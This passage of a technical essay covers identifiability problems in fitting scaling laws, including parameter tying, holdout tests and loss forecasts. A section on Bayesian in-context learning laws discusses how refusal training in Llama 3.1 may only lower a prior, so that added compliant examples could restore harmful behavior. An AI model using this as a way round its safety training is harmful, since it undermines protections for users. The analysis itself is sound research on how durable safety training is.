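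But an easier search does not make the data more informative, so *A* and *B* remain just as uncertain if all the training runs share one ratio of data to model size. The exact regression step also requires squared errors in the loss itself, so it does not work with the original Chinchilla procedure's Huber penalty on logarithms. On 217 of the Chinchilla runs, β was 0.46 with squared error and 0.41 with a Huber penalty. Researchers who want to limit the influence of odd runs can use Mlodozeniec and Frei's branch-and-bound method, which works with most penalties but takes far more computation.

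### Five methods on noisy data

The researchers then added noise and compared five methods, with 9,216 fits for each. They chose difficult conditions, with α = 0.465, β = 0.155 and ranges whose centers drifted as budgets grew. The true allocation exponent for model size was 0.25. The simulated experiments had two to four budgets, 4 to 32 runs per budget and three levels of noise.

| Method | Largest error in the allocation exponent |
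|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716% |
| Five-parameter search from one random start | 296% |
| Five-parameter search from a grid, squared error | 74% |
| Five-parameter search from a grid, as in the Chinchilla paper | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

An error of 716% puts the exponent outside the range from 0 to 1, so the fitted value has no sensible meaning. The study emphasizes the largest errors because developers usually run a scaling study only once and cannot tell whether their estimate has one of these large errors.

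The gap between the last two methods is weak evidence for variable projection. Each figure comes from a single worst fit, and the two methods had about the same typical accuracy. The noise also suited variable projection, because it was normally distributed in the loss and had no outlier runs. The noise was also strong, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2, compared with the researchers' estimates of about 0.01 to 0.05 from real experiments.

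The case against Approach 2 is stronger. Even with equal exponents and perfectly centered ranges, where it has no bias, its estimates under realistic noise had about eight times the variance of those from variable projection or a careful five-parameter search. It would therefore need about eight times as many runs to be equally precise.

A recovery result applies to the code and settings that produced it. In an early version of the study, a five-parameter search on noise-free data missed *A* by as much as 30%. In the later version, the same kind of search had errors of around 0.00001%. Researchers should therefore test the software they will use instead of relying on published results for a method with the same name.

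### When the assumed formula is wrong

All these simulations generate losses from the Chinchilla law and then fit the same law to them. This can reveal a bad search, a weak experiment or a bug, but it cannot show that real losses follow a different law. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the process behind real behavior is probably more complex than any formula being tested.

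A stronger test simulates data from one formula and fits a different one to it. Wilson and Collins simulated players who learned which of two options paid better but also had a fixed preference for one side. When they fitted a formula without that preference, they recovered the learning rate and the randomness of choice poorly, a problem they would have missed if the simulated players had no side preference. They recovered both much better after adding a parameter for the preference.

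For a scaling law, the researcher could simulate losses from an alternative law, such as two power laws joined in the middle or a law in which model size and data interact, and then fit the Chinchilla law to them. The alternative may have no parameter that corresponds to *A* or α, so the researcher has to compare quantities that both laws define, such as the best model size for a given compute budget or the loss of a larger model. If the fit recovers these quantities under several plausible alternatives, the researcher can trust them more than the individual parameters.

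The researcher should also check whether fitting the wrong formula produces a visible mismatch with the data. In another example, Wilson and Collins fitted one learning formula to data from two simulated learners, only one of which followed it. Simulations from the fitted formula reproduced the progress of the learner that followed it but not the progress of the other. If a wrong formula does reproduce the data, the error won't show in the residuals, and the researcher needs a different experiment to tell the formulas apart.

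### Language models trained on known data

Simulated losses come from a formula that researchers wrote. Researchers can instead train small language models on artificial text whose structure they control. The losses then come from actual training, but some of the correct parameter values are still known.

The floor of a scaling law is a good candidate. Suppose a program writes text with 16 different tokens. In 80% of cases the next token follows a fixed rule, and otherwise it is one of the other 15, chosen at random. The unpredictability of this text sets the lowest possible average loss:

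$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{15} \approx 1.04$$

A researcher can train models of several sizes on the text, fit the scaling law, and check whether the fitted floor is near 1.04. A fitted floor of 0.8 or 1.2 would show that the formula, the experiment or the search is at fault, even if the curve passes close to every loss. The researcher can test a fitted prior belief in the same way, because they decide how often each pattern appears in the training text.

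The exponents are harder to test this way because they depend on the architecture and the training method as well as the text, so the program that writes the text does not determine their true values. A method that works on artificial text may also fail on natural language, which has many kinds of structure at once and an unknown floor.

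## When may several parameters be forced to share one value?

When a recovery test shows that an experiment cannot determine all of a formula's parameters, the researcher can run a better experiment or use fewer parameters. Parameter tying reduces the number of parameters by forcing several to share one value. For example, METR uses one slope β for every language model, and Volkova and colleagues kept the same five parameters for every optimizer.

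Forcing several parameters to share one value makes the remaining parameters easier to determine, because more data inform each one. But it also assumes that the true values are equal. If ten tasks are fitted with one exponent but actually have different ones, the fitted value is a compromise that may be wrong for all ten, and the other parameters shift to compensate. Confidence intervals usually get narrower whether or not the assumption is true, so a narrow interval is not evidence for it.

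### Full tying, partial pooling and fixed values

Statisticians call full tying "complete pooling". *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) contrasts it with no pooling, where each group of data has its own parameter value, and with partial pooling. In partial pooling, each group also has its own value, but these values are assumed to come from a common distribution, whose mean and spread are also estimated. The guide often recommends complete pooling as a first option, because it has the fewest parameters and predicts new data more robustly than no pooling.

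Partial pooling moves each group's estimate toward the average, and it moves uncertain estimates further. Suppose that the exponents in a set of tasks average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that one task's own data give an estimate of 0.50. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.10, partial pooling moves it to about 0.38. If the standard error is 0.02, partial pooling moves it only to about 0.48.

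Forcing groups to share one value can change an estimate a great deal when the groups differ. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) studied how one aggressive episode sets off others among young psychiatric inpatients with autism. The expected size of a cascade was 9.09 with complete pooling and 2.92 with partial pooling. Patients with very frequent episodes biased the complete-pooling estimate.

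A researcher can also fix a parameter at a value from earlier work, as the study of algorithmic progress did with the floor of its scaling law. The parameter is then no longer fitted, so the new intervals don't include the uncertainty in the earlier estimate unless the researcher repeats the fit with other plausible values.

### In-context learning as a logistic curve

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) show what tying parameters can achieve and how hard the results are to interpret. They assume that a language model uses the examples in its prompt to infer which task it faces, and derive a formula for how its predictions should improve with more examples.

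Suppose the prompt contains *n* examples of one task. Before the first example, the language model gives this task a prior probability ρ⁺ and gives all the alternatives together ρ⁻ = 1 − ρ⁺. An example has probability *P*⁺ if the task is the right one and *P*⁻ under the alternatives. By Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies the odds in favor of the task by *P*⁺/*P*⁻. Real examples can carry more or less evidence than this, so Arora and colleagues replace *n* with *Kn* and call *K* the efficiency of in-context learning. After *n* examples the odds are

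$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

To convert these odds into a probability, take their logarithm and apply the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). The language model then predicts the next example with an average of *P*⁺ and *P*⁻, weighted by that probability:

$$p(n) = P^- + (P^+ - P^-)\,\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)$$

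This is an ordinary logistic curve in the number of examples. Someone who had never heard of Bayes' theorem could fit the same curve and name its four parameters differently, so a close fit supports the shape and says little about beliefs. Each parameter depends on a particular feature of the curve:

| Feature of the curve | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Level reached after many examples | *P*⁺ |
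| Level before the rise | *P*⁻ |
| Steepness of the rise | *K* log(*P*⁺/*P*⁻), which gives *K* once both levels are known |
| Number of examples at the midpoint | Prior odds ρ⁺/ρ⁻, once the steepness is known |

Suppose *P*⁺ is 0.9, *P*⁻ is 0.1 and *K* is 0.1. With a prior of 1%, the curve reaches its midpoint after about 21 examples. Lowering the prior tenfold moves the midpoint to about 31. So if safety training lowered only the prior of some harmful behavior, a user could bring the behavior back by adding a few more examples to the prompt.

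### When one plateau is out of sight

A prompt cannot contain fewer than zero examples, so if the prior is fairly high, the curve has already begun to rise at *n* = 0 and the lower plateau is never visible. The next table shows two invented sets of parameters that produce nearly the same data.

| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper plateau *P*⁺ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lower plateau *P*⁻ | 0.50 | 0.05 |
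| Prior ρ⁺ | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Efficiency *K* | 0.52 | 0.072 |
| Predicted probability, 0 examples | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2 examples | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| 5 examples | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| 10 examples | 0.784 | 0.781 |
| 15 examples | 0.795 | 0.793 |

The curves never differ by more than about 0.003, yet *K* is seven times as large in A as in B. Far above the midpoint, the data determine only the upper plateau, how fast the curve approaches it, and the product (*P*⁺ − *P*⁻)ρ⁻/ρ⁺. A lower *P*⁻ can offset a higher prior, and *K* changes with both.

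If the data don't reach the upper plateau instead, they determine *P*⁻, the rate of the rise, and the product (*P*⁺ − *P*⁻)ρ⁺/ρ⁻. Halving the upper plateau then has almost the same effect on the observed part of the curve as halving a small prior.

Tying a parameter across tasks can settle such ambiguities. Suppose several tasks are fitted with one shared *K*, and the other tasks, whose whole curves are visible, give a value of 0.52. The fit then produces curve A for this task. But if the task really follows curve B, the fit still produces something close to A, with a prior of about 0.60 instead of the true 0.84. The residuals are too small to reveal the mistake.

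### What tying did for the predictions

Arora and colleagues tested their law on artificial text from five hidden Markov models, which are programs that produce tokens while moving at random among unseen states. Each program counted as one task. They trained small transformers on the text, then measured how well the transformers predicted the last token of each example as the prompt grew. They left out transformers with one or two layers, which did not learn from examples in the prompt.

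With *M* tasks, the full law has *M*² probabilities, one for each task's examples under each of the *M* hypotheses. Adding *M* priors and one *K* gives *M*² + *M* + 1 parameters, or 31 for five tasks. Only *M* of the probabilities appear directly in the data, as the levels that the curves approach. The rest describe how likely a task's examples would be under a wrong hypothesis.

The researchers tried two ways of tying these hidden probabilities. One gives a task's examples the same probability under every wrong hypothesis, which turns the full law into exactly the logistic curve above. The other gives each hypothesis a single probability for examples of all the other tasks. Both reduce the count to 3*M* + 1, or 16 parameters. (The paper names the schemes "scoring-wise" and "sampling-wise", but its main text and appendix disagree about which is which.)

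The table compares these laws with three rivals by their typical error, as a fraction of the average observed probability. The logistic rival is a logistic curve in log *n* instead of *n*. The last column gives the error when each law is fitted to the first 5% of every curve and used to predict the rest.

| Law | Parameters for five tasks | Error when fitted to whole curves | Error when predicting the last 95% |
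|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.182 |
| Bayesian, scoring-wise tie | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.049 |
| Bayesian, sampling-wise tie | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.060 |
| Power law | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.114 |
| Logistic in log *n* | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.081 |

The untied law fits whole curves slightly better than the tied ones but predicts three to four times worse. This overfitting is unsurprising because the law has more parameters than data points to fit. When each example is ten tokens long, a full prompt holds about 93 examples, so the first 5% of each curve has about five points. That gives about 25 points across all the curves for a law with 31 parameters.

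These results justify tying the parameters when predicting from very short curves, but they do not show that all wrong hypotheses are equally wrong. The tied law's advantage over the rival laws faded quickly. Averaged over network sizes, its error after fitting the first 10% of each curve was 0.044, slightly worse than the power law's 0.042. The two laws' errors remained close at 20% and 50%.

It is also unclear whether the Bayesian theory explains the advantage at 5%, because the tied law shares *K* and a set of priors across tasks, while the alternatives are fitted to each curve separately. A fairer comparison would use a plain logistic curve in *n* with the same amount of sharing.

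Tying parameters made almost no difference on seven publicly available language models from the Gemma and Llama families. In an early version of the paper, all six laws had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168 when fitted to whole curves.

The researchers could also check the fitted priors, because they had drawn equal amounts of the artificial text from all five programs. A language model that had learned these proportions should start with a prior of 0.2 for each program. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. *K* was higher for longer examples, which carry more evidence.

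This is encouraging, though a method that determined the priors poorly might also return roughly equal values, especially if the search started from equal values. Unequal proportions, such as 60% from one program and 10% from each of the others, would be a harder test. The fitted priors were also closer to equal when the test examples were longer, but a true prior should not depend on their length, since the language model and its training text were the same.

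### Did safety training lower only the prior?

Arora and colleagues then used their law to study post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its post-trained version. One test used requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, with compliant answers as the examples in the prompt. It measured how likely the model was to begin its own answer by complying. Three other tests used questions about personality traits such as narcissism.

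They concluded that post-training merely reduced the prior probability of harmful behavior and left its learnability from examples intact. However, the fitted values show that other parameters changed too:

| Test | *K*, Base | *K*, Instruct | Upper plateau, Base | Upper plateau, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
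| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(Each personality test has two plateaus, one for the trait and one for its opposite.) Taken at face value, the first row means that post-training more than halved the level that compliance could reach after many examples, which is a large change in learnability. *K* also fell by more than half on all three personality tests, although the speed of learning also depends on *P*⁻.

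The fitted values may be wrong, because the Instruct curve may not have levelled off by the end of the prompt. If it had not, a plateau of 0.39 with one prior would fit about as well as a plateau of 0.78 with half that prior. The change could then be entirely in the prior, as Arora and colleagues believe, or largely in the plateau. A profile likelihood for the upper plateau would show how tightly the data constrain it. The fit is also loose here. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the error was about 19% of the average probability on the requests to refuse, compared with about 2% on the personality tests.

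Arora and colleagues also cite that the law's probability for the harmful task eventually approaches 1 in both versions. But the formula guarantees this whenever *P*⁺ is greater than *P*⁻ and *K* is positive, and their software forces *P*⁺ to be greater in the tied versions, so no data could have led to a different result. The law can describe a behavior that examples fail to restore only through a low upper plateau, which is what the fit to the refusal data produced.

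Tying the hidden probabilities cannot have caused the personality results, because with two tasks the tied and untied laws both have seven parameters. The shared *K* is a more likely source of error. If post-training made a language model slower to adopt narcissism but no slower to adopt its opposite, a single *K* could not represent the difference, which would have to appear in the fitted priors or plateaus instead.

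The experiments on artificial text support a weaker version of the claim. A small amount of further training on text from only one of the five programs changed the small transformers' priors strongly and their plateaus little. More training changed both, but it also made the fits worse. For the largest network, the error rose from 0.029 to 0.113, so the parameters after heavy training come from a law that no longer describes the curves well.

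In these experiments, larger transformers seemed to keep more of their knowledge of the suppressed tasks when all the models were trained for the same number of steps. The gap mostly disappeared in a fairer comparison, where the models were trained with equal compute. The researchers attribute the gap to small networks that had not finished learning.

Nobody seems to have replicated the comparison between Base and Instruct. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest independent evidence. It gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often began with a wrong prior but updated it broadly as Bayes' theorem requires, and most of their errors came from the prior. That makes it reasonable to treat priors and updating as separate quantities, at least for coins. It is not evidence about whether safety training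 changes the priors or the updating. Experiments on a language model's internal activations could also address that question.

### Shared exponents in reinforcement learning

Researchers also tie parameters across model sizes, in the hope of learning about large language models from cheaper small ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In an appendix they fit the share of test problems that a language model fails:

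$$L = F + \frac{\lambda}{1 + (D/D_0)^{\beta}}, \qquad F = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$$

Here *D* is the amount of training data, *N* is the number of weights, and *F* is the failure rate that remains after unlimited training, which falls as *N* grows. Training can lower the failure rate by at most λ, *D*₀ is the amount of data that achieves half that reduction, and β sets how sharply the curve falls. Each model size has its own λ and *D*₀.

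Tan and colleagues fitted the shared parameters, including α and β, to language models with up to 32 billion weights and reused those values for a model with 72 billion. They then adjusted λ and *D*₀ to fit that model's own learning curve, and the fit was good. But λ sets the height of the fall and *D*₀ sets its position, so two of the curve's main features came from the data it was supposed to predict. The match mainly supports the shared steepness and the shared formula for the final failure rate.

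A genuine forecast would need a rule for λ and *D*₀. When Tan and colleagues fitted the first 30% of each training run, λ rose from 0.07 at 3 billion weights to 0.33 at 32 billion, then fell slightly to 0.31 at 72 billion. *D*₀ showed no clear trend. From the smallest model to the largest, its values were about 5,100, 3,700, 4,600, 3,600 and 5,900. The researchers describe these parts of the formula as underdetermined and offer the formula only as a starting point for further work.

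Their main law is simpler. For each language model, the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as the logarithm of compute or data grows, and two shared parameters determine the slopes of these lines:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

In this law *K*max is the steepest slope any size could reach, and *N*₀ (unrelated to the one above) is the size at which the slope is half as steep. For the instruction-tuned language models, a fit to the early part of each training run gave a *K*max of 0.128 and an *N*₀ of 17.3 billion weights. A fit to the models up to 32 billion weights gave 0.144 and 28.3 billion. Both pairs imply a slope of 0.103 at 72 billion weights, and both fits have an *R*² of at least 0.995. The fits therefore determine the slope at that size much better than they determine *K*max, which Tan and colleagues take to be a "theoretical limit". For Llama 3 the same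 formula fits well with a *K*max between 0.07 and 0.09, so different families may share the formula but not its values.

Plateaus are hard to estimate in this field too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits success rates with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, with parameters for its ceiling, steepness and midpoint. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tried such a curve, but most training runs had stopped well before the ceiling and the data barely constrained it, so the paper used a straight line instead. Near the midpoint of the S, the line's slope is a quarter of the steepness times the height of the S, so it measures only their product. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that both shapes described its observed training runs well. Dropping the ceiling is more honest than tying it to a value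 from another language model, but the fit then can't predict where improvement will stop.

### Testing a tie

If the tied formula is a special case of the untied one, a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. The researcher fits both and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. If the tie is correct and the data are plentiful, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each parameter the tie removes. A researcher could use this test to check the claim that only the prior changed between Llama 3.1 Base and Instruct. One fit would give the two models separate priors but the same *K*, *P*⁺ and *P*⁻, and the other would let all four differ. For a single behavior the tie removes three parameters, so a doubled difference above 7.8 would be evidence against the claim at the 5% level.

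Information criteria make a similar comparison and also work when neither formula is a special case of the other. Each criterion is minus twice the log-likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter, and a lower total is better. The penalty per parameter is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the number of observations in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

Researchers may have good reason to keep a shared value that fails such tests. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect things such as false statements. Wu and Wei first estimated how many labelled examples a probe needs to get halfway from chance to its best performance, separately for each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5. They then replaced the seven estimates with one constant divided by the square root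 of model size. They had rounded the exponent to one half from an estimate of 0.51, which had a standard error of 0.15.

This raised the typical deviation from 0.017 to 0.030 across 70 measurements. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, twice the difference in log-likelihood is about 80, far above the threshold of 12.6 for six parameters. The tie is also worse by AIC and BIC. The tied law puts the number of examples required at about 4,800 instead of 8,200 for the smallest language model, and at 400 instead of 240 for the largest. But unlike seven separate numbers, it can be used to make a prediction for an eighth size. When Wu and Wei's laws were fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

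Held-out error can therefore favor a shared value that a likelihood test rejects. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) found this with older methods such as random forests. Ding compared a single exponent for all datasets with a separate one for each, in six families of methods. AIC favored separate exponents in every family, by 65 to 908 points. Yet in five of the six, the shared exponent lowered *R*² by at most 0.011, and in three it also worked nearly as well on datasets not used to estimate it. Each dataset kept its own floor and coefficient, which could compensate for much of the difference in exponents. Ding concludes that a shared exponent compresses the data well but is not a universal constant.

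A model whose parameters are forced to share one value can predict well near the observed sizes and still fail at larger scales. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that if a total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a single power law fitted to it will predict too little beyond the largest observed size. Suppose one kind of failure grows from 90 to 900 as language models become 100 times larger, while another grows from 10 to 1,000. A single power law through the totals, 100 and 1,900, predicts about 36,000 failures after another hundredfold increase. If each kind kept following its own power law, the total would be 109,000, with 100,000 from the faster-growing kind. The proof does not cover kinds of failure that level off or disappear with scale, which can make a single power law predict too much.

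Finally, a researcher can change which parameters are tied and check whether the conclusion changes. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) compares two laws for vision-language models, both with exponents shared across groups and with separate ones. With shared exponents, one law had a lower error on held-out model sizes, 0.058 against 0.066, but the interval for the difference included zero. Lourie and colleagues' ranking of two transformer designs changed when both designs had to share one floor. When that happens, the ranking depends on the tie as much as on the data, and the researcher needs training runs at larger sizes to settle it.

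## Does accurate prediction of new data show that the parameters are right?

Correctly predicting the loss of a larger model is a harder test of a law than fitting the data used to estimate its parameters. But laws with quite different parameter values can make the same correct prediction. How strongly a correct prediction supports the fitted values depends on which data the researcher held out and on what other values would have predicted.

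### Three ways to hold out data

In random cross-validation, a researcher removes a few observations at random, fits the formula to the rest, predicts the removed ones, and repeats this with other observations. A stricter test is to remove a whole condition, such as every run at one model size. In held-out extrapolation, the researcher fits the formula to one range of conditions and predicts results beyond it.

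The three-size example from earlier sections shows how much the choice matters. The true law has a floor of 1.8. Suppose a researcher trains ten models at each size and wrongly fits a law without a floor, *L* = *A*/*N*^α.

| Test | What the law has to predict | Error, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | One run, with nine others of the same size in the fit | Up to 0.02 |
| Leaving out a condition | All runs at the middle size | 0.03 |
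| Held-out extrapolation | A model 100 times larger than any in the fit | 0.37 |

Random cross-validation detects overfitting well, but it barely reveals the missing floor, because the nine remaining runs keep the curve at about the right height. Leaving out a condition shows whether the formula works for a size or type of task it was not fitted to, but if the omitted size is in the middle, the fit still includes smaller and larger sizes. Only the extrapolation makes the mistake obvious, because the law predicts a loss of 1.49 for the large model, which is below the true floor.

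Extrapolation tests a fitted model only in the direction of the extrapolation. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses separate tests for the runs with the most compute and the runs with the most data. *Skaling* also uses two separate tests. One is cross-validation across its whole grid of runs. The other, which is more practical, predicts the eight runs with the most compute at each ratio of data to model size from the runs with less compute.

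In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) measured the gap between these tests on Delphi, a set of language models trained by the open research project Marin. They fitted a Chinchilla law to 81 small runs and used TabPFN, a neural network for tables of numbers, to correct its errors. When they left out one compute budget within the fitted range, the average error was 0.0044 nats (the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms). At 333 times the largest fitted budget, the error was 0.032 nats, about seven times as large. They also tried XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and chose its settings by leaving out one budget at a time. Its average error on the seven larger runs was 0.128 nats, so settings that work well inside the range may not work beyond it.

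### Choosing a formula after seeing the test data

Held-out data stop being a fair test once a researcher uses them to choose the formula. Suppose that ten formulas have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2% when they predict one large run. If the researcher tries all ten and reports the best, its error has an even chance of being below 0.17%. The chosen formula will probably do no better than the others on the next run, even though this result looks like a very accurate forecast. Real formulas make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

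Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, compared small language models' representations of words with human ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation depends on which layer supplies the representations. The average was 0.050 with the final layer and 0.128 when the best layer was chosen separately for each of the five tests. Choosing layers this way also raised the correlation for an untrained network, from −0.007 to 0.028.

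The safest remedy is to record the forecast before the result exists. On 25 August 2026, Li and Liu froze a forecast for a language model with 535 billion weights that Marin was still training. Their forecast had an average error of 0.0216 on the next 14 measurements, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's scaling law. The forecast's 90% interval contained all 14 measurements.

The comparison was uneven, because Li and Liu's method used five early measurements from the run and Marin's law used none. Without those five measurements, the error of Li and Liu's method was 0.0788, worse than Marin's. The 14 measurements also come from a single run, between about 4% and 15% of the way through training, so they are far from independent. The run was then marked as crashed in the public log, which left the forecast of its final loss untested.

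### A power law that failed criteria set in advance

Researchers can also decide in advance what would count as an adequate fit. Feng and Frank did this in the same October 2026 study, for models with 14 million and 92 million weights. They trained these models on 25,000 to 3.2 million words of either transcribed speech from children's homes or artificial dialogue written for children. At eight dataset sizes, they measured the loss on held-out text and fitted a power law with a floor. Before looking at the results, they set five criteria:

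1. The exponent lies between 0.05 and 1.5, has a reasonably narrow interval, and comes out the same from different starting values.
2. The power law's AICc (explained below) is at least 2 points lower than that of a log-linear curve, which is a straight line in the logarithm of dataset size. It is at most 2 points higher than that of a log-quadratic curve, which adds a squared term.
3. The weighted *R*² is at least 0.98, with no very large residuals and no long runs of residuals with the same sign.
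4. When each size is left out in turn, the law predicts at least seven of the eight to within two standard deviations, and its average error is at most 10% above that of the log-quadratic curve.
5. Separate fits to three random samples of the text agree with the combined fit.

No fit passed all five, for either kind of text or either model size. For the smaller model trained on home recordings, the power law had a high weighted *R*² of 0.965 but a worse AICc than the log-linear curve (71.9 against 58.5). In representative tests that left out one size at a time, the law predicted at most two of the eight sizes to within two standard deviations. Most of the eight lay inside the fitted range, so the law failed even where it didn't have to extrapolate.

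AICc is a version of the Akaike information criterion for small datasets. The ordinary AIC estimates how well a fitted formula would predict a new dataset collected under the same conditions. Its penalty of 2 per parameter is too small when there are few observations, so AICc adds a correction:

$$\mathrm{AICc} = -2\ln \hat{L} + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the highest likelihood the formula can reach, *k* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of observations. With eight observations, the total penalty is 6.4 for two parameters, 12 for three and 40 for five. With 240 observations, the penalty for five parameters is about 10.3, close to the penalty of 10 in ordinary AIC. Only differences in AICc between formulas fitted to the same data are meaningful.

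The power law has three parameters and the log-linear curve has two, so the penalty accounts for 5.6 of the 13.4 points between them, or 9.3 if the size of the noise counts as another parameter. The rest of the gap is there because the log-linear curve also fitted more closely. This is surprising, because a power law with a tiny exponent and a very low floor is almost a straight line in the logarithm of dataset size. Limits on the parameters may have ruled out such values, or the search may have missed them. The losses may also have fallen more steeply on this scale as the datasets grew, whereas a power law always flattens.

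The log-linear curve is not the true law either, since it would eventually predict a negative loss. AICc shows only which candidate is likely to predict better in the same range, so it cannot replace an extrapolation test.

Feng and Frank used one training recipe throughout, and when they compared it with seven alternatives in 20 settings, it was never the best. The shape of the curve may therefore partly reflect poor training at some dataset sizes, and they do not conclude that power laws fail for small datasets in general.

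### Forecasts of loss that succeeded

Delphi is one of the clearest successes. Will Held and the Marin community fitted a scaling law to runs that used 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Before their largest run, they registered a prediction of its final loss. That run trained 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and used 10²³ operations, more than 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to the description published with one of the Delphi models, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

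The 0.2% figure describes one run. Li and Liu calculate that, across all seven larger runs, the team's forecasts were off by an average of 0.0182 nats on Paloma, a collection of test texts. Li and Liu's own Chinchilla fit to the small runs was off by an average of 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. Accurate forecasts were therefore not guaranteed, which makes the team's result more persuasive.

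Other recent forecasts have been similarly accurate. *Universal scaling law* (2026) predicted to within 0.3% the final loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which used about 130 times the compute of the smaller models in the fit. But the fit also included three early measurements from MAI-Base-2, and Microsoft had already published the law for the final loss. The new part of the forecast was the path of the loss during training, which it predicted with an average error of 0.34%. *Predict before you train* (2026), which studies models of particle physics instead of language, fitted a law to runs with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and predicted five runs with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the maximum was 0.66%.

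### What a correct forecast supports

These successes are good evidence that loss continues to follow a smooth curve when developers scale up a consistent recipe, but weaker evidence that the individual parameters are right. The three laws from an earlier section, in which the improvement comes from size, data or both, illustrate why. They agree on the small runs, which all used 20 tokens per weight. The next table compares their forecasts for a larger run at that ratio with their earlier forecasts for a run with more data.

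| Law | 10 billion weights, 20 tokens per weight | 1 billion weights, 200 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only size matters | 2.17 | 2.58 |
| Both matter (true) | 2.13 | 2.33 |
| Only data matters | 2.10 | 2.10 |

Both false laws predict the loss of the run in the middle column to within 2%, even though that run uses 100 times as much compute as the largest fitted run. They miss the loss of the run in the last column by about 10%, though it uses only ten times as much. The run in the last column is therefore a much better test for separating the effects of size and data.

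A forecast as accurate as Delphi's would reject both false laws in this example, but only because the calculation treats the exponents as known. In a real fit, the exponents can also change to compensate. Delphi's own small runs allow this kind of ambiguity, as they are one of the four collections for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found laws that fitted at least as well as the standard one but made very different forecasts.

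A correct forecast supports a parameter's fitted value when other values would have led to a different forecast. In the three-size example, floors of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 fit the small models about equally well, but their forecasts for a model with 100 billion weights are 0.06 apart. If that model's loss matches the forecast from the 1.8 floor and repeated runs vary by 0.01, the result is good evidence for a floor near 1.8. The researcher can calculate these forecasts before training the large model to see which parameters the run would test. After the run, the researcher can add the result to the data and recompute the profile likelihood to see how much each parameter's interval narrowed.

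A correct prediction is also stronger evidence for the exponent when it extrapolates further. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that a way of enlarging models during training improves the exponent of the scaling law. The law, fitted to runs with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, correctly predicted the loss of a run with eight times the largest fitted compute. But changing the exponent by 0.01 changes the part of the loss above the floor by only about 2% over a factor of eight, compared with 6% over Delphi's factor of 333.

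Formulas with different shapes can predict the same held-out runs well. Zhao and Ren fitted two formulas to Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion weights and used them to predict the losses of larger runs. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a quadratic surface in the logarithms of model size and data. The quadratic has no parameters for a loss floor or scaling exponents. If it curves upward, as a flattening loss curve does, it must eventually predict that larger models perform worse. It can therefore forecast better within this range without being the true law.

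### What a failed forecast counts against

A forecast can fail even when the formula is right. The search for the parameters may have stopped early, the small runs may have left the parameters poorly determined, or the large run may have used worse training settings. Li and Liu's Chinchilla forecast for Delphi was inaccurate, but the error alone does not show the cause.

When a prediction fails, refitting with the new result included can help show whether the formula was wrong or the parameters were poorly estimated. Suppose the researcher in the three-size example had estimated a floor of 1.7 and therefore predicted 1.81 instead of 1.87. A refit moves the floor to about 1.8, and the curve then passes close to all four losses, so the formula was right and the first estimate was poor. If the researcher had used the law without a floor, no parameter values would fit all four losses, and the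 refitted curve would still miss some by about 0.1, ten times the noise.

### Forecasts of performance on tasks

Developers usually care more about what a language model can do than about its loss. Researchers therefore look for downstream scaling laws, which predict performance on tasks such as answering exam questions. These laws have been much less reliable than those that predict loss.

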